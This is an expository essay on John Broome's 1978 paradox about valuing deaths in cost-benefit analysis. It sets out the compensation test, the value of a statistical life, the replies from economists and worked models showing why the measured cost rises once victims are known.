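# Broome's "Trying to Value a Life": does the cost of a death depend on knowing who will die?

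## How economists put a money value on deaths

Officials use cost-benefit analysis to judge public projects such as roads, dams and safety rules. They express each gain and loss in money and compare the totals. Many such projects cause deaths. Traffic on a new road will kill some of its users, and people can die during the construction of large works. To count these deaths in the analysis, a government needs a money figure for a death. Since the 1960s, economists have derived that figure from how much money people accept to take small additional risks to their own lives, or pay to remove such risks.

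In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), John Broome, then an economist at Birkbeck College, London, and later a moral philosopher, argued that the way economists put a money value on deaths is illegitimate. His article centres on what is called Broome's paradox: a project that will kill one person can pass a cost-benefit test while the victim is unknown and fail it once the victim is known, even if the project and the number of deaths stay the same. The paradox arises from the way economists define a cost.

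### The compensation test

Broome works with a version of cost-benefit analysis called the compensation test, under which a project is good if its gainers could compensate its losers and still be better off. An official asks each person who would lose from the project for the smallest sum they would regard as full compensation, and records it as the value of the loss. The official then asks each person who would gain how much they would pay, at most, for the benefit. Suppose that 400 drivers would each pay £50 a year for a bypass, and that ten households beside the new road would each want £1,500 a year to put up with the noise. The benefits come to £20,000 a year and the costs to £15,000, so the drivers could compensate the households in full and still be £5,000 a year better off.

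Most economists use a form of the test that goes back to Nicholas Kaldor. As Linnerooth (1982) explained in *Murdering Statistical Lives...?*, it requires only that the gainers could compensate the losers, not that they actually do. The bypass would therefore pass even if the households were left with the noise and no compensation. Broome assumes that the compensation is paid because, in his view, most people recognised by 1978 that the test was invalid otherwise. With payment, the test reduces to the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few people would dispute that criterion, so Broome is examining the method in its least controversial form.

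The households are asking for a compensating variation, which is the amount of money that, paid to or taken from a person after a change, returns them to their earlier level of well-being. A household that receives £1,500 a year once the bypass opens is exactly as well off as it was when the street was quiet. Economists also use the equivalent variation, which is the amount that, given or taken instead of the change, would affect a person's well-being as much as the change does. If losing £1,200 a year without the bypass would be just as bad for a household as the noise, its equivalent variation is a loss of £1,200 a year.

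In symbols, let U(X, m) be a person's well-being when the world is in state X and the person has money m, and let a project move the person from (X₀, m₀) to (X₁, m₁). The compensating variation c and the equivalent variation e are the amounts that satisfy:

U(X₁, m₁ − c) = U(X₀, m₀)

U(X₀, m₀ + e) = U(X₁, m₁)

For a loss, both amounts are negative. They can differ because c measures the loss in money held after the change and e measures it in money held before it.

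The difference is a technicality for most losses, but it matters for death. Broome asks the reader to suppose that the death is immediate and that the victim may leave no bequests. Money is then of no use to the victim, so no payment, however large, can restore the well-being they would have had if they had gone on living, and no finite value of c satisfies the first equation. The cost of the death is infinite only in this sense. The equivalent variation is finite, at least in principle, because nobody can give up more than they own to escape a project that would kill them.

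The two simplifying assumptions exclude some people who might name a price for their own death, such as a parent who could leave the money to a family or a patient with a good year left to spend it. But these cases are exceptions, and Linnerooth, who writes from the economists' side, also grants that under most circumstances no amount of money compensates a person for certain death.

If one death counts as an infinite cost, no finite benefit can outweigh it. Every project that kills somebody then seems bound to fail a cost-benefit test, except perhaps one that also saves lives. Broome thinks this is plainly wrong. He imagines a project that would spare millions of people great suffering but is certain to kill somebody while it is being carried out, and he does not believe that the single death is enough to rule the project out. In practice, governments have agreed with him. Banzhaf (2013),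 in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, reports that the economist Jack Carlson noticed in 1963 that certain dams caused more deaths than their flood control was expected to prevent. The authorities went ahead because the dams would provide electricity and irrigate land.

### Pricing the risk instead of the death

Broome attributes the standard remedy to the economist E. J. Mishan and his textbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1969). Governments seldom know whom a project will kill when they launch it, but they know it will slightly raise the risk of death for many people. Most people will accept a finite sum for a small added risk. The analyst therefore asks each exposed person what payment would make up for the risk, adds the answers, and enters the total as the cost of the deaths.

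Suppose a project exposes 10,000 people to an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and each of them accepts $1,000 in return. The payments total $10 million. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one, so the project costs $10 million per expected death. If its benefits are worth $12 million, they exceed the payments by $2 million, and the project passes the cost-benefit test.

The "expected" number of deaths is a statistical average. If the 10,000 risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, and two or three people might. A different project might be certain to kill exactly one of the 10,000, with each equally likely to die. Each person's risk is still 1 in 10,000, so a person who cares only about that risk will still accept $1,000, and the cost in the analysis will still be $10 million. Broome's argument concerns projects of this second kind, in which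 someone is certain to die but nobody knows who.

Economists call the resulting figure the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per expected death. The name can mislead, and Andersson and Treich (2009), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, warn that the figure does not measure what a person would pay to avoid certain death or accept to face it. Somebody who accepts $1,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million. That person would probably also refuse $5 million for an even chance of death, because the compensation people require rises faster than the risk.

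Most official uses of the figure concern safety measures, where people pay to reduce a risk instead of being paid to accept one. Andersson and Treich imagine a city of 100,000 people where a road scheme would cut expected deaths from five a year to two. If every resident would pay $150 a year for the scheme, the city could raise $15 million to prevent three expected deaths, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. An analyst who already has such a figure from other evidence can apply it to a new scheme without asking the residents what they would pay.

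Governments publish figures for this purpose. The version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) in effect from 20 March 2026 puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, preventing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen since then because prices and real incomes have risen.

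### Where the method came from

The idea predates Mishan's work, where Broome thought it originated. Andersson and Treich trace it to a 1962 article by the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze, which appeared in French and remained little known until the American economist Thomas Schelling made a similar proposal in English in 1968.

In *Penser et calculer économiquement correct*, Drèze (2003) describes the 1962 article as a reply to two French road engineers, C. Abraham and J. Thédié. In 1960 they had proposed to value a life by adding the victim's future earnings to the damages that courts award to bereaved relatives. Drèze objects that this method would make the life of a pensioner who is single worth nothing. He starts instead from choices that people already make. A driver who knows that the train is safer takes the car anyway to save time, and a buyer who knows that a more expensive car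 is safer may still prefer to spend the money on something else. Both accept some risk in exchange for time or money, and Drèze concludes that public spending on roads should follow the same trade-offs.

Drèze illustrates this with a Belgian crossroads. Traffic lights would cost three to five million francs and leave some risk of fatal accidents. A roundabout would almost eliminate fatal accidents but cost 19 million, enough to build six units of social housing. Studies of wages in dangerous jobs, purchases of safety equipment and survey answers suggested that people wanted about 1,500 francs to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which makes 150 million francs per expected death. Drèze infers that it would be worth building about ten roundabouts in the hope of preventing a single fatal accident.

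Pricing risks put a much higher value on deaths than the earnings method did, which counts against the idea that economists began doing it to make that value lower. Drèze recalls an American car manufacturer that expected about 180 deaths from badly placed fuel tanks. It valued each life at $200,000, or $36 million in total, and decided not to modify the cars. At the $3 million to $6 million per life that Drèze considered correct in 2003, the total would have been between $540 million and just over $1 billion, and the manufacturer would have had to modify the tanks.

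Schelling came to the subject differently, through military planning. Banzhaf recounts that analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, completed a study in 1950 of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. They gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, and their calculations favoured large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force, many of whose commanders were former pilots, was furious. RAND's economists accepted that planners needed some rate of exchange between lives and dollars, but had no reliable way to find it. Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his doctoral dissertation under Schelling and Arthur Smithies, tried to infer the rate from the Air Force's own spending. Its spending on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied that it valued a crew member's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million, depending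 on the assumptions. These figures reflected how much the commanders valued the crews' lives and took no account of how much the crews valued their own.

Schelling (1968), in *The life you save may be your own*, changed whose valuation counts. According to Banzhaf, he asked "Worth to whum?" and answered that what matters is the worth to the people who may die. Those people choose among risks in their jobs and purchases, so the value has to be one they place on risk. Schelling also coined the term "value of statistical life" and distinguished statistical victims, known only as a number of expected deaths, from identified victims, who are known beforehand. In his best-known illustration, the public will send money to a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation, but hardly anybody will give to prevent a slight rise in deaths from deteriorating hospitals.

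Gould and Thaler (1980), in *Public Policy Toward Life Saving*, distinguish the sympathy that a known person arouses in others from the information that people have about their own chances of survival. Sympathy explains the response to the girl, but Broome's paradox depends on information. A person who accepted $1,000 for a small risk will refuse any sum after learning that he or she will die, even if nobody else cares.

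Broome's mistake about who first priced risks does little harm to his argument, since it was Mishan who combined that pricing with the compensation test. But it does affect how readers understand the method's purpose. Broome presents Mishan as turning to risks to avoid an infinite cost, whereas Drèze and Schelling had turned to them because people actually choose between risks.

The British economist Michael Jones-Lee did most to turn the idea into a theory, in an article in January 1969, a doctoral thesis in 1971 and a fuller article in 1974. He often receives credit for the first formal theory of the value of a statistical life, although Andersson and Treich trace the standard model to Drèze's 1962 article as well. In Jones-Lee's version, a person values wealth on one scale if alive and on another if dead, and weights the two by the probabilities of survival and death. From this he derived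 the compensating variation for any change in risk. For very small changes, the price per unit of risk is the same whether the risk rises or falls, so a single figure can be used for projects that endanger people and projects that protect them.

British officials were at that time valuing road deaths by lost output, which again counted the death of a retired person as costing nothing. Jones-Lee wanted to base the figure on people's own preferences instead, partly for consistency. Analysts already valued ordinary goods by what consumers would pay for them, and preferences about road safety were just as relevant, though harder to discover without a market. He also wanted results that did not depend on the ideology of the minister who commissioned the study, as they would if each minister made an ethical judgement about what a life is worth. He accepted that a cost-benefit analysis based on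 preferences gives a government only part of what it needs to decide.

Jones-Lee asked people about their preferences directly, a method most economists then distrusted. The answers were inconsistent. In a national survey for the Department of Transport in the early 1980s, he and his colleagues asked what people would pay for a device that cut a driver's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 5, and for another that cut it to 8. About a third of respondents gave the same non-zero sum for both. The answers implied a value per statistical life of £1.21 million for the larger reduction and £2.21 million for the smaller. Jones-Lee believed that clearer questions and time for reflection would bring out more consistent preferences. Broome's objection would apply even to consistent answers, because respondents do not know whether they will be among those who die.

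## Broome's argument and the economists' replies

Broome accepts that people will take a modest sum in return for a small added risk. He denies that adding up those sums gives the cost of a death, and he thinks officials can see this before a project begins.

### Why the payments fall short

The project described earlier would certainly kill exactly one of 10,000 people, each of whom accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk. If officials approve it, a person we can call Anna will die. She is alive when they consider the project, and no finite sum would compensate her for her death. The officials cannot name her, but they know that someone is in her position and would refuse any offer if warned.

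Broome concludes that Anna's $1,000 does not measure her loss. She accepted it only because she did not know that she would be the victim. The other 9,999 people come to no harm and are each $1,000 richer. Her ignorance is the only reason the bill comes to $10 million. If officials had to compensate people for what the project actually does to them, the bill would be infinite.

Broome also puts the argument more directly. The compensation test justifies a project because nobody is worse off once the losers have been paid. But even if officials pay everything they promised, one person will still be dead and therefore worse off, so the justification fails. This version is harder to answer because it does not depend on what officials knew or why Anna agreed.

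The premise that somebody will die is safer for large projects than for small ones. If people run independent risks, everyone may survive, but the chance of that shrinks quickly as projects grow. When ten deaths are expected, the chance that everyone survives is about 1 in 22,000, so officials planning a national road programme can treat some deaths as certain.

Broome generalises the point by distinguishing two ways to value a project. An ex ante valuation relies on people's choices about risks, before anyone knows exactly how the costs and benefits will fall. An ex post valuation is made when the project goes ahead and its effects on each person are clear. He argues that the ex post valuation is correct because it measures the value of the project itself, whereas the ex ante valuation measures only the value of the expectations the project creates.

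The ex ante figure can still be a good approximation of the ex post one. Suppose engineers have not settled the route of a bypass, and ten of 400 households will end up beside it. Each household would want £1,500 a year to tolerate the noise, and might accept about £37.50 a year for a 1 in 40 chance of it. The total is £15,000 a year, which is also what the ten households would ask for once they knew the route. With deaths, the ex ante cost is $10 million and the ex post cost is infinite, so one cannot approximate the other. Broome therefore calls the ex ante valuation of deaths worthless, and adds that officials can know this when they make it.

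### The five cases

Three of Broome's five cases concern a plan to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. The disease is fatal without treatment, and only tests in a government laboratory can detect it.

Suppose officials are deciding on the closure today and the results will arrive tomorrow. Today each person has only some chance of having the disease, so modest payments will satisfy everyone and the closure passes. Tomorrow the patients will know who they are, no payment will satisfy them, and the closure would fail by an infinite margin. This supports the premise about what officials know, because they would be approving a closure that they expect to fail the same test a day later.

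In another version, a computer has already put the patients' names in a sealed box, and the closure passes the test only because nobody has opened it. Who will die is already settled, which supports the premise that the victims are particular people even when nobody can name them. If officials knew the names but had not told the patients, and the patients still accepted a small sum, it would be hard to deny that the payments reflect only ignorance, as Broome concludes, and that relying on them is unfair.

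The examples of the sealed box and the secret list are persuasive partly because they involve misconduct. Officials who hide the names wrong the patients in a way that road builders do not, because nobody can look up who will die on a new road. Broome answers that closer study of the present could remove at least some of our ignorance about most future events, and that it hardly matters whether anyone can do that study yet. When the results are due tomorrow, nobody can learn the names today, but people only have to wait. A critic could object that a crash ten years from now may depend on events that nothing in the present settles, so that there is not yet any fact about who will die. That would be a reason to treat the road differently from the sealed box, but it would not answer Broome's more direct argument, which requires only that somebody has died by the end.

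The fourth case compares a project that will kill one person whose name everybody knows with a project that will kill a thousand people nobody can identify. If the thousand victims come from a population of ten million, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000. At $1,000 a person, those deaths cost $10 billion. The single known death has an infinite cost, so the method favours the project that kills a thousand. This case also supports the premise that the victims are particular people. Each of the thousand will lose as much as the named person, and the method goes wrong even if officials conceal nothing.

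Economists have a partial defence. Hammitt and Treich (2007) point out in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* that economists have been careful to say that the value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk that are similar across the people affected. An analyst who respects that limit will not use this method to rank the two projects. But officials may still have to choose between them, and the limit leaves them without a way to do so.

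Broome's last case involves a risk so small that people ignore it. Suppose nobody asks for compensation for a 1 in 10 million chance of death. The government of a country of 50 million people could then impose that risk on everyone, and five people would die at no recorded cost. The case suggests that the sums people accept depend on what they notice rather than on what the victims lose.

In practice, analysts can avoid this result by applying a standard figure. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per expected death, the same risk counts as $1.42 per person, or $71 million in total. Mishan (1985), in *Consistency in the Valuation of Life*, suggested a similar remedy for irrational answers about tiny risks. The economist could look for a range of larger risks over which people's answers rise in proportion to the risk, then apply that rate to the smaller ones. This gives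 the five deaths a cost only by replacing people's actual answers, which is awkward for Mishan because his main defence of the method is that each person's own valuation should count.

### Mishan's appeal to each person's own judgement

Mishan made that defence in a passage of his 1969 textbook that Broome quotes at length. He grants that people may be poorly informed about a risk, or may be natural optimists who overestimate their chances of survival. Economists nevertheless agree to treat each person as the best judge of his or her own interest, whether as an article of faith, a political principle or a matter of convenience. If someone says that a certain sum makes up for a risk, the analyst has to accept that sum as the cost of the risk.

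Broome replies that Mishan is defending the wrong point, because it does not matter whether Anna has estimated her odds correctly. She may know that they are exactly 1 in 10,000 and still not know that she will die, so she cannot know that her interest is to refuse every offer. "To know a probability is only a certain sort of ignorance," he writes. People may well understand their own interests better than others do, but nobody who is ignorant of the future can know them accurately.

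Broome also finds a more practical defence in the passage: decisions made in ignorance are imperfect, but nothing better is available. He accepts that this is sometimes true but denies it here, because officials do not need to ask 10,000 people about a risk to estimate the cost of the death. They already know that somebody will die and that no finite payment would be enough for that person, so they can work out the ex post cost at once.

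This second answer is less secure than the first. The 10,000 people can also know that one of them will die and that no payment would be enough for the victim, so officials know nothing more than they do unless they are hiding a list of names. But Anna is deciding whether to accept a risk to herself, and for that she would need to know whether she is the victim, while officials can add up the effects on everyone without a name. Broome and his critics disagree about whether officials should add up effects in this way or defer to what each person has agreed to.

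### The critics

The *Journal of Public Economics* printed three replies in October 1979, along with an answer from Broome. Jones-Lee (1979), in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*, attacks the premise that no finite sum would compensate the victim. Broome had excluded bequests to keep his example simple. In a passage that Linnerooth quotes, Jones-Lee objects that people who care about their dependants, and can leave them money, have a use for money even if they die. He accepts that one can "construct paradoxes for extreme cases" in which selfish people face immediate death, but thinks it would be much harder to provoke the same outrage with real-world examples.

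Linnerooth agrees with Jones-Lee about bequests but thinks they change the argument only in degree. Many people believe their families need their company and support more than their money, and would not give up their lives to leave a legacy.

Feldman (1997), an economist who shares some of Broome's doubts, illustrates how large the gap can be in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*. He models a person who has $25,000 to spend and life insurance worth three times as much. If this person's choices about small risks imply a value of $5 million per expected death, the heirs would have to receive an extra $67.5 million to make the person indifferent between living and dying. A project with one victim and benefits of $20 million would then pass a cost-benefit test if the victim was unknown and fail if the victim was known. The figures depend on Feldman's assumptions about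 the person's concern for the heirs and fear of death, but they show that the paradox can arise when every cost is finite. Hammitt and Treich reach the same conclusion for people who face a high risk of death but not certain death.

Jones-Lee also criticised an analogy that Broome uses to show that an infinite cost in money need not mean an infinite loss. Broome imagines paying compensation in roses. No number of roses would make up for a serious loss, but nobody would conclude that the loss was infinitely bad. Jones-Lee pointed out that people can exchange roses for other things, which Broome had overlooked. Linnerooth accepts the correction but does not think it helps economists, because a dead person cannot exchange excess money for anything, whereas a living person can sell excess roses and buy something better.

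Jones-Lee and Broome continued to argue through the 1980s. Broome held that public decisions should rest on people's interests, and that their preferences are an unreliable guide to those interests. Jones-Lee replied in 1989 that most people, given adequate information about the likely consequences, would want safety decisions to follow their own considered preferences. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether adequate information means knowing one's odds of dying, as Jones-Lee assumes, or knowing whether one will die.

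James Buchanan and Roger Faith defended the method on different grounds in their reply, *Trying again to value a life* (1979). The economist Usher, in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector* (1985), quotes their central claim that one project is Pareto-superior to another only if everyone affected agrees to it, in words or by their choices. They call this a Wicksellian test, after the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted public spending to require something close to unanimous consent. If all 10,000 people accept $1,000 and agree to the project, it passes. Anna agreed with the rest, and her death does not cancel her agreement. This challenges Broome's inference that, because somebody has died, the project was never justified. Usher thinks Buchanan and Faith are right and Broome is wrong.

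Their position is most persuasive when nobody could have known more. Usher mentions economic research on when knowledge benefits society and when it does not, and insurance is a good illustration. Homeowners can all gain from fire insurance because none of them knows whose house will burn down. If somebody published a reliable list of next year's fires, no company would insure the houses on it, and their owners would bear the whole loss. Nobody accuses insurers of exploiting their customers' ignorance. But the comparison is limited, because the owner of a burnt house receives a payment that makes up for much of the loss, whereas Anna receives the same $1,000 as everyone else and dies before she can spend it.

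Unanimity is less persuasive when officials know who will die. Patients who agree to the closure of their treatment centre because officials have kept quiet have not given consent worth respecting. A defender of Buchanan and Faith could add the condition that officials must share what they know. This would rule out the secret list but not the sealed box. An official who wanted the closure would have good reason to leave the box shut, since opening it would end the agreement.

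In 1985 Mishan still held that each person should put their own value on a change in risk. But he did not expect people to feel the same about a risk that will kill an uncertain number, an equal risk that is certain to kill a fixed number, and one that will wipe out a whole community. An analyst could therefore tell the 10,000 people that one of them is certain to die, and record the compensation they then ask for. Their answers would reflect everything that officials know about the project. Broome would still object that the person who will die did not know this when answering.

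The third reply was *A note on 'trying to value a life'* (1979), a two-page paper by Alan Williams, a health economist at the University of York. Hammitt and Treich count it among the critical responses. Williams had earlier favoured a different kind of cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst helps a public body define its aims and then achieve as much as it can with its budget. The value of a life is then inferred from what the body spends. If the last £1 million that a roads agency spends prevents two deaths, the agency is in effect paying £500,000 to prevent each one. Nobody has to say what they would accept for their own death, so Broome's premise about compensation does not apply. The drawback is that the figure depends on the agency's aims and budget instead of the preferences of the people at risk, which were the basis of the method that Mishan and Jones-Lee were defending.

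Broome kept his position. When he reprinted the article in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), he repeated the charge that the roots of the literature are insecure and considered only the compensation test. In *How to value a person's life*, a lecture at the Brocher Foundation, Broome (2022) said that economists had turned from deaths to risks to preserve an ideology. He argued that when their method implied that any project that kills somebody is bad, they should have concluded that compensation is a poor measure of value.

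By then Broome had also withdrawn a concession he made in 1978, that the gainers can compensate the losers if the benefits exceed the losses. In the lecture he cites Robin Boadway's 1974 proof that this is not always so. The analyst adds up the compensating variations at the prices that hold before any compensation is paid. The payments change how much people have to spend, which changes prices, so the agreed sums may no longer be enough to compensate the losers.

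However, Broome no longer calls people's answers about risk worthless. He accepts that they provide useful information about how much people value their lives, as long as the analyst adjusts for money being worth more to some people than to others, and less to anyone who may soon die.

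## Why the measured cost rises when the victims are known

Broome rejected pricing risks, so he needed another way to avoid concluding that any project that kills somebody must be wrong. He argued that a project is good if it passes the compensation test, but not necessarily bad if it fails.

### Broome's way out

A project fails the test when its gainers cannot fully compensate its losers, so somebody will lose from it. Broome points out that a project can harm some people and still do more good than harm, and he sees no reason to believe that every good project must leave enough money to compensate everyone. A project may therefore still be acceptable even if it causes a death whose cost in money is infinite. But the test becomes useless for projects that kill, because a wasteful dam and a scheme that spares millions great suffering both fail it if each kills someone. Officials need some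 other way to distinguish them.

Broome's comparison with roses shows that the choice of measure can make a cost infinite. A road that destroyed somebody's home would have an infinite cost in roses, but officials might still approve it after recalculating the cost in money. Money can measure bigger losses than roses can, but it cannot measure death. Broome stresses he has made "no fancy claim that the value of life is infinite".

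Linnerooth revised the comparison to show why money fails as compensation for a risk of death. She imagined a rare rose that needs sun and lasts a few hours in a drizzle but only a few seconds in a downpour. The harder it rains, the more compensation a person needs and the less use the rose is. Money has the same defect, because a person who faces a greater risk of death is less likely to live to spend it.

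Broome put the point mathematically for utilitarians, who judge a project by the total well-being it produces, although he said in 1978 that he did not share their view. Let c again be a person's compensating variation. Taking c away after the project returns the person to their original well-being, so the project's effect on them equals the well-being that c brings:

change in well-being = c × V

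V is the person's marginal utility of money, the well-being they gain from one more unit of money. It is averaged over the whole amount c and taken in the person's situation after the project. An analyst who adds up the values of c without multiplying each by V assumes that money is worth the same to everybody. For a person whom the project kills, c is infinitely negative and V is zero, because money is no use to them. The loss of well-being may well be finite, but infinity multiplied by zero has no definite value, so the formula does not give the size of the loss.

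The equivalent variation avoids this problem because it measures the loss in money the person holds while alive, when money is still worth something to them. Broome accepted that it could be finite in theory. But an analyst would have to find the sum whose loss would be exactly as bad for someone as death, an idea he called "conceptually staggering", and he saw no real possibility of doing so in practice. Linnerooth doubted that the sum always exists, because there must be some level of debt at which the person would be indifferent between living and dying. Someone who would rather live with any amount of debt than die might hand over everything they own to escape death, and that payment would still understate their loss.

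### A model with two people

Hammitt and Treich explain the paradox with a simple model. A person has wealth w and survives the coming period with probability p. Each dollar adds the same amount to the person's well-being if they live and nothing if they die, so their expected well-being is pw. A project that adds a risk of death x reduces the chance of survival to p − x. The compensation C(x) must bring expected well-being back to where it was:

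(p − x)(w + C(x)) = pw

C(x) = xw/(p − x)

As x increases, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so the compensation rises faster than the risk. The compensation becomes infinite when x equals p, which is Broome's case of certain death.

Suppose two people each have $100,000 and would certainly survive without the project (p = 1). The project adds an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows anything more, each needs $11,111 in compensation. If they learn that one faces a 20% risk and the other faces none, the endangered person needs $25,000 and the safe person needs nothing, an average of $12,500. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases.

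Suppose the project gives each person a $12,000 benefit. It passes the test when the risks are unknown, because $12,000 is more than $11,111, but fails when they are known, because $12,000 is less than $12,500. The safe person could not make up the difference even by giving away the whole benefit, since the endangered person would then have $24,000 but needs $25,000.

Average expected well-being, however, is the same in both cases. If the risks are unknown, each person has a 90% chance of living to enjoy $112,000, a prospect worth $100,800. If they are known, the endangered person's prospect is worth $89,600 and the safe person's is worth $112,000, which also averages $100,800. Without the project the average would be $100,000, so the project is an improvement by this standard. It fails the test only when people know who is endangered.

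This result supports Broome's view that a project can fail the test and still be good, but it is less favourable to his claim that the ex post valuation is correct. Hammitt and Treich point out that while the risks are unknown, the two people are alike and money is worth the same to both, so adding up their payments gives the right answer. Once they know their risks, the total is misleading, because a dollar is worth less to the endangered person, who has only an 80% chance of living to spend it.

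Multiplying each payment by the recipient's chance of survival corrects the error. When the risks are unknown, 90% of $11,111 is $10,000. When they are known, 80% of $25,000 is $20,000, and averaging this with the safe person's zero again gives $10,000. In general, the corrected payment is (p − x) × C(x), which equals xw for any risk short of certain death. As the risk approaches certainty, the corrected payment approaches pw, or $100,000 here, so Broome's infinity multiplied by zero has a definite limit in this model. The $100,000 does not indicate the value of a real life, because the model assumes that life is worth nothing without money.

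The equivalent variation E(x) needs no such correction here. It is what a person would pay to stop the project:

p(w − E(x)) = (p − x)w

E(x) = xw/p

Each of two people would pay $10,000 to avoid an unknown 10% risk. If the risks are known, one would pay $20,000 and the other nothing, so the average is still $10,000. To avoid certain death, a person would pay all of w. An analyst who uses this measure must value the benefit the same way. A promise of $12,000 is worth $10,800 beforehand if the recipient has a 10% chance of not living to spend it. That is $800 more than the cost of the risk and matches the gain in expected well-being.

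### How far the result extends

The model treats every dollar as equally valuable to a person who survives. But most people are risk-averse, meaning an extra dollar matters less to them the more they have. Hammitt and Treich show that risk aversion strengthens the effect on compensating variations, because people who have been compensated for part of a risk are richer and want more for the rest. It also changes equivalent variations, but in the opposite direction. The table compares the average sum per person for the same project in the simpler model and in one where well-being rises with the square root of wealth.

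| Average sum per person | Risks unknown | Risks known |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compensation to accept the project, simple model | $11,111 | $12,500 |
| Payment to stop the project, simple model | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Compensation to accept the project, risk-averse people | $23,457 | $28,125 |
| Payment to stop the project, risk-averse people | $19,000 | $18,000 |

Knowing the risks therefore raises the measured cost of a dangerous project if the analyst uses compensating variations, but lowers it if the analyst uses equivalent variations for risk-averse people. Broome's paradox is a special case of the first effect. The second could lead officials to approve a project they would have rejected if they had known less.

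Knowing who will benefit also affects the measured value of projects that save lives. Suppose two people with $100,000 each have an 80% chance of survival, and a safety programme would raise it by an average of 10 percentage points. If they do not know who will benefit, each will pay up to $11,111. If they know that one will gain 20 points and the other nothing, the first will pay up to $20,000 and the second nothing, an average of $10,000. A programme that costs $10,500 a head would therefore pass if the beneficiary was unknown and fail if the beneficiary was known. This is the reverse of the public's generosity towards the six-year-old girl in Schelling's example. Hammitt and Treich conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not explain the preference for saving identified people, and they point instead to political causes, such as empathy and the fear of being blamed for a visible death.

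The examples so far assume that everyone starts with the same risk. When risks differ, knowing who is in danger can make a safety programme look more valuable. Suppose ten people will die and a programme would save five of them. In the simple model, if the danger is spread over 1,000 people with $100,000 each, they will pay about $502,500 in total. If only 20 people are in danger, they will pay about $666,700 for the same five lives, because people who are likely to die have less reason to keep their money. If people are risk-averse, the total can rise or fall, since fewer people are paying but each pays more.

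In the simple model, knowing who will die changes the average only because money becomes worthless to its owner at death. If instead a dollar left to heirs matters as much to a person as a dollar they live to spend, and death is as bad for them as losing an amount β, the compensation for a risk x is xβ. Because this rises in proportion to the risk, the average is the same whether or not anyone knows who bears the risk, and even certain death has a finite price. Jones-Lee was therefore right that bequests matter to the paradox, but they remove it completely only if people value money for their heirs as highly as money for themselves and are not risk-averse. Risk-averse people would still want more for each further increase in risk, because the compensation they had already received would have made them richer. The person in Feldman's example cannot meet both conditions, since the heirs would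 need $67.5 million, not the $5 million implied by choices about small risks.

Hammitt and Treich also warn that people can use information about risks strategically. Opponents of a dangerous project could publish the names of those most exposed, and its supporters could press for a decision before those people are identified. An analyst who counts expected deaths, or expected years of healthy life, avoids this problem because neither figure changes when the victims become known.

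### Small risks and large ones

Linnerooth takes a position between Broome and the economists he attacked. She thinks pricing deaths before they occur is legitimate when the risks are small, but not when they are large. The two-person model shows why the size of the risk matters. A person with $100,000 who is otherwise certain to survive would need $10.001 in compensation for a 1 in 10,000 risk and would pay $10 to avoid it, a difference of a tenth of a cent. For a 50% risk, the person would need $100,000 but pay only $50,000, and for a 90% risk, they would need $900,000 but pay only $90,000. When the risk is small, money keeps almost all its worth to the person, and the payments are a reasonable guide to how much well-being is at stake.

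She is mainly concerned with life-saving programmes that help people already in great danger. Somebody with terminal cancer may sensibly spend a fortune on a treatment that will probably fail, because the money is of little other use to them. The same money could keep other people alive. If a government measured the treatment's benefit by this willingness to pay, it would overstate the benefit.

Linnerooth gives the example of a planned power station with money for only one of two safety measures. Scrubbers would clean the air for a large population at low risk, while changes on the site would protect a few workers at high risk. The scrubbers would save more years of life, but the workers would pay more for each unit of risk removed, so total willingness to pay could favour protecting them. Linnerooth does not rule out giving the workers priority to spread risk more fairly, but she denies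 that their willingness to pay is enough to justify it.

Her distinction supports most official uses of the value of a statistical life, since road schemes and safety rules usually change each person's risk only slightly. Analysts can also use it to price the project that will kill one of 10,000 people, because nobody's risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. Broome could still reply that Anna dies without adequate compensation. But Linnerooth defends the payments as an estimate of the well-being at stake, and that estimate can be sound even though somebody is harmed.

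### Broome's case for weighting the payments

Broome came closer to this view in his 2022 lecture, where he argued that a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of, so its badness must be proportional to its probability. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death is therefore one ten-thousandth as bad as death. Compensating variations do not follow this rule. In the two-person example, a 20% risk is twice as bad as a 10% risk but requires 2.25 times the compensation. Broome compares measuring risks by compensation to using a rod that keeps changing length, because money becomes less valuable to a person as their risk of death increases.

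Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, uses the same principle to argue that a statistical life and an identified life have the same value. If the members of a group are alike in every way that affects the value of their lives, and a threat will kill one of them at random unless society pays to prevent it, the outcome is equally bad whoever dies. The expected badness of doing nothing therefore equals the badness of one particular person's death, so society should pay the same amount to remove the threat as to save a named member of the group. Broome sets fairness aside and assumes that society should judge a risk by its possible outcomes. Buchanan and Faith would not accept that assumption, because for them the agreement people give beforehand is what counts.

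Broome therefore wants analysts to weight people's payments by what money is worth to each of them. His 2024 article focuses on differences between rich and poor, and criticises the method that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2023 to estimate the social cost of carbon. This is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Deaths made up more than half of the estimate. The EPA valued them by willingness to pay, which it assumed to be proportional to each country's income per head, so one Swiss life counted about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives.

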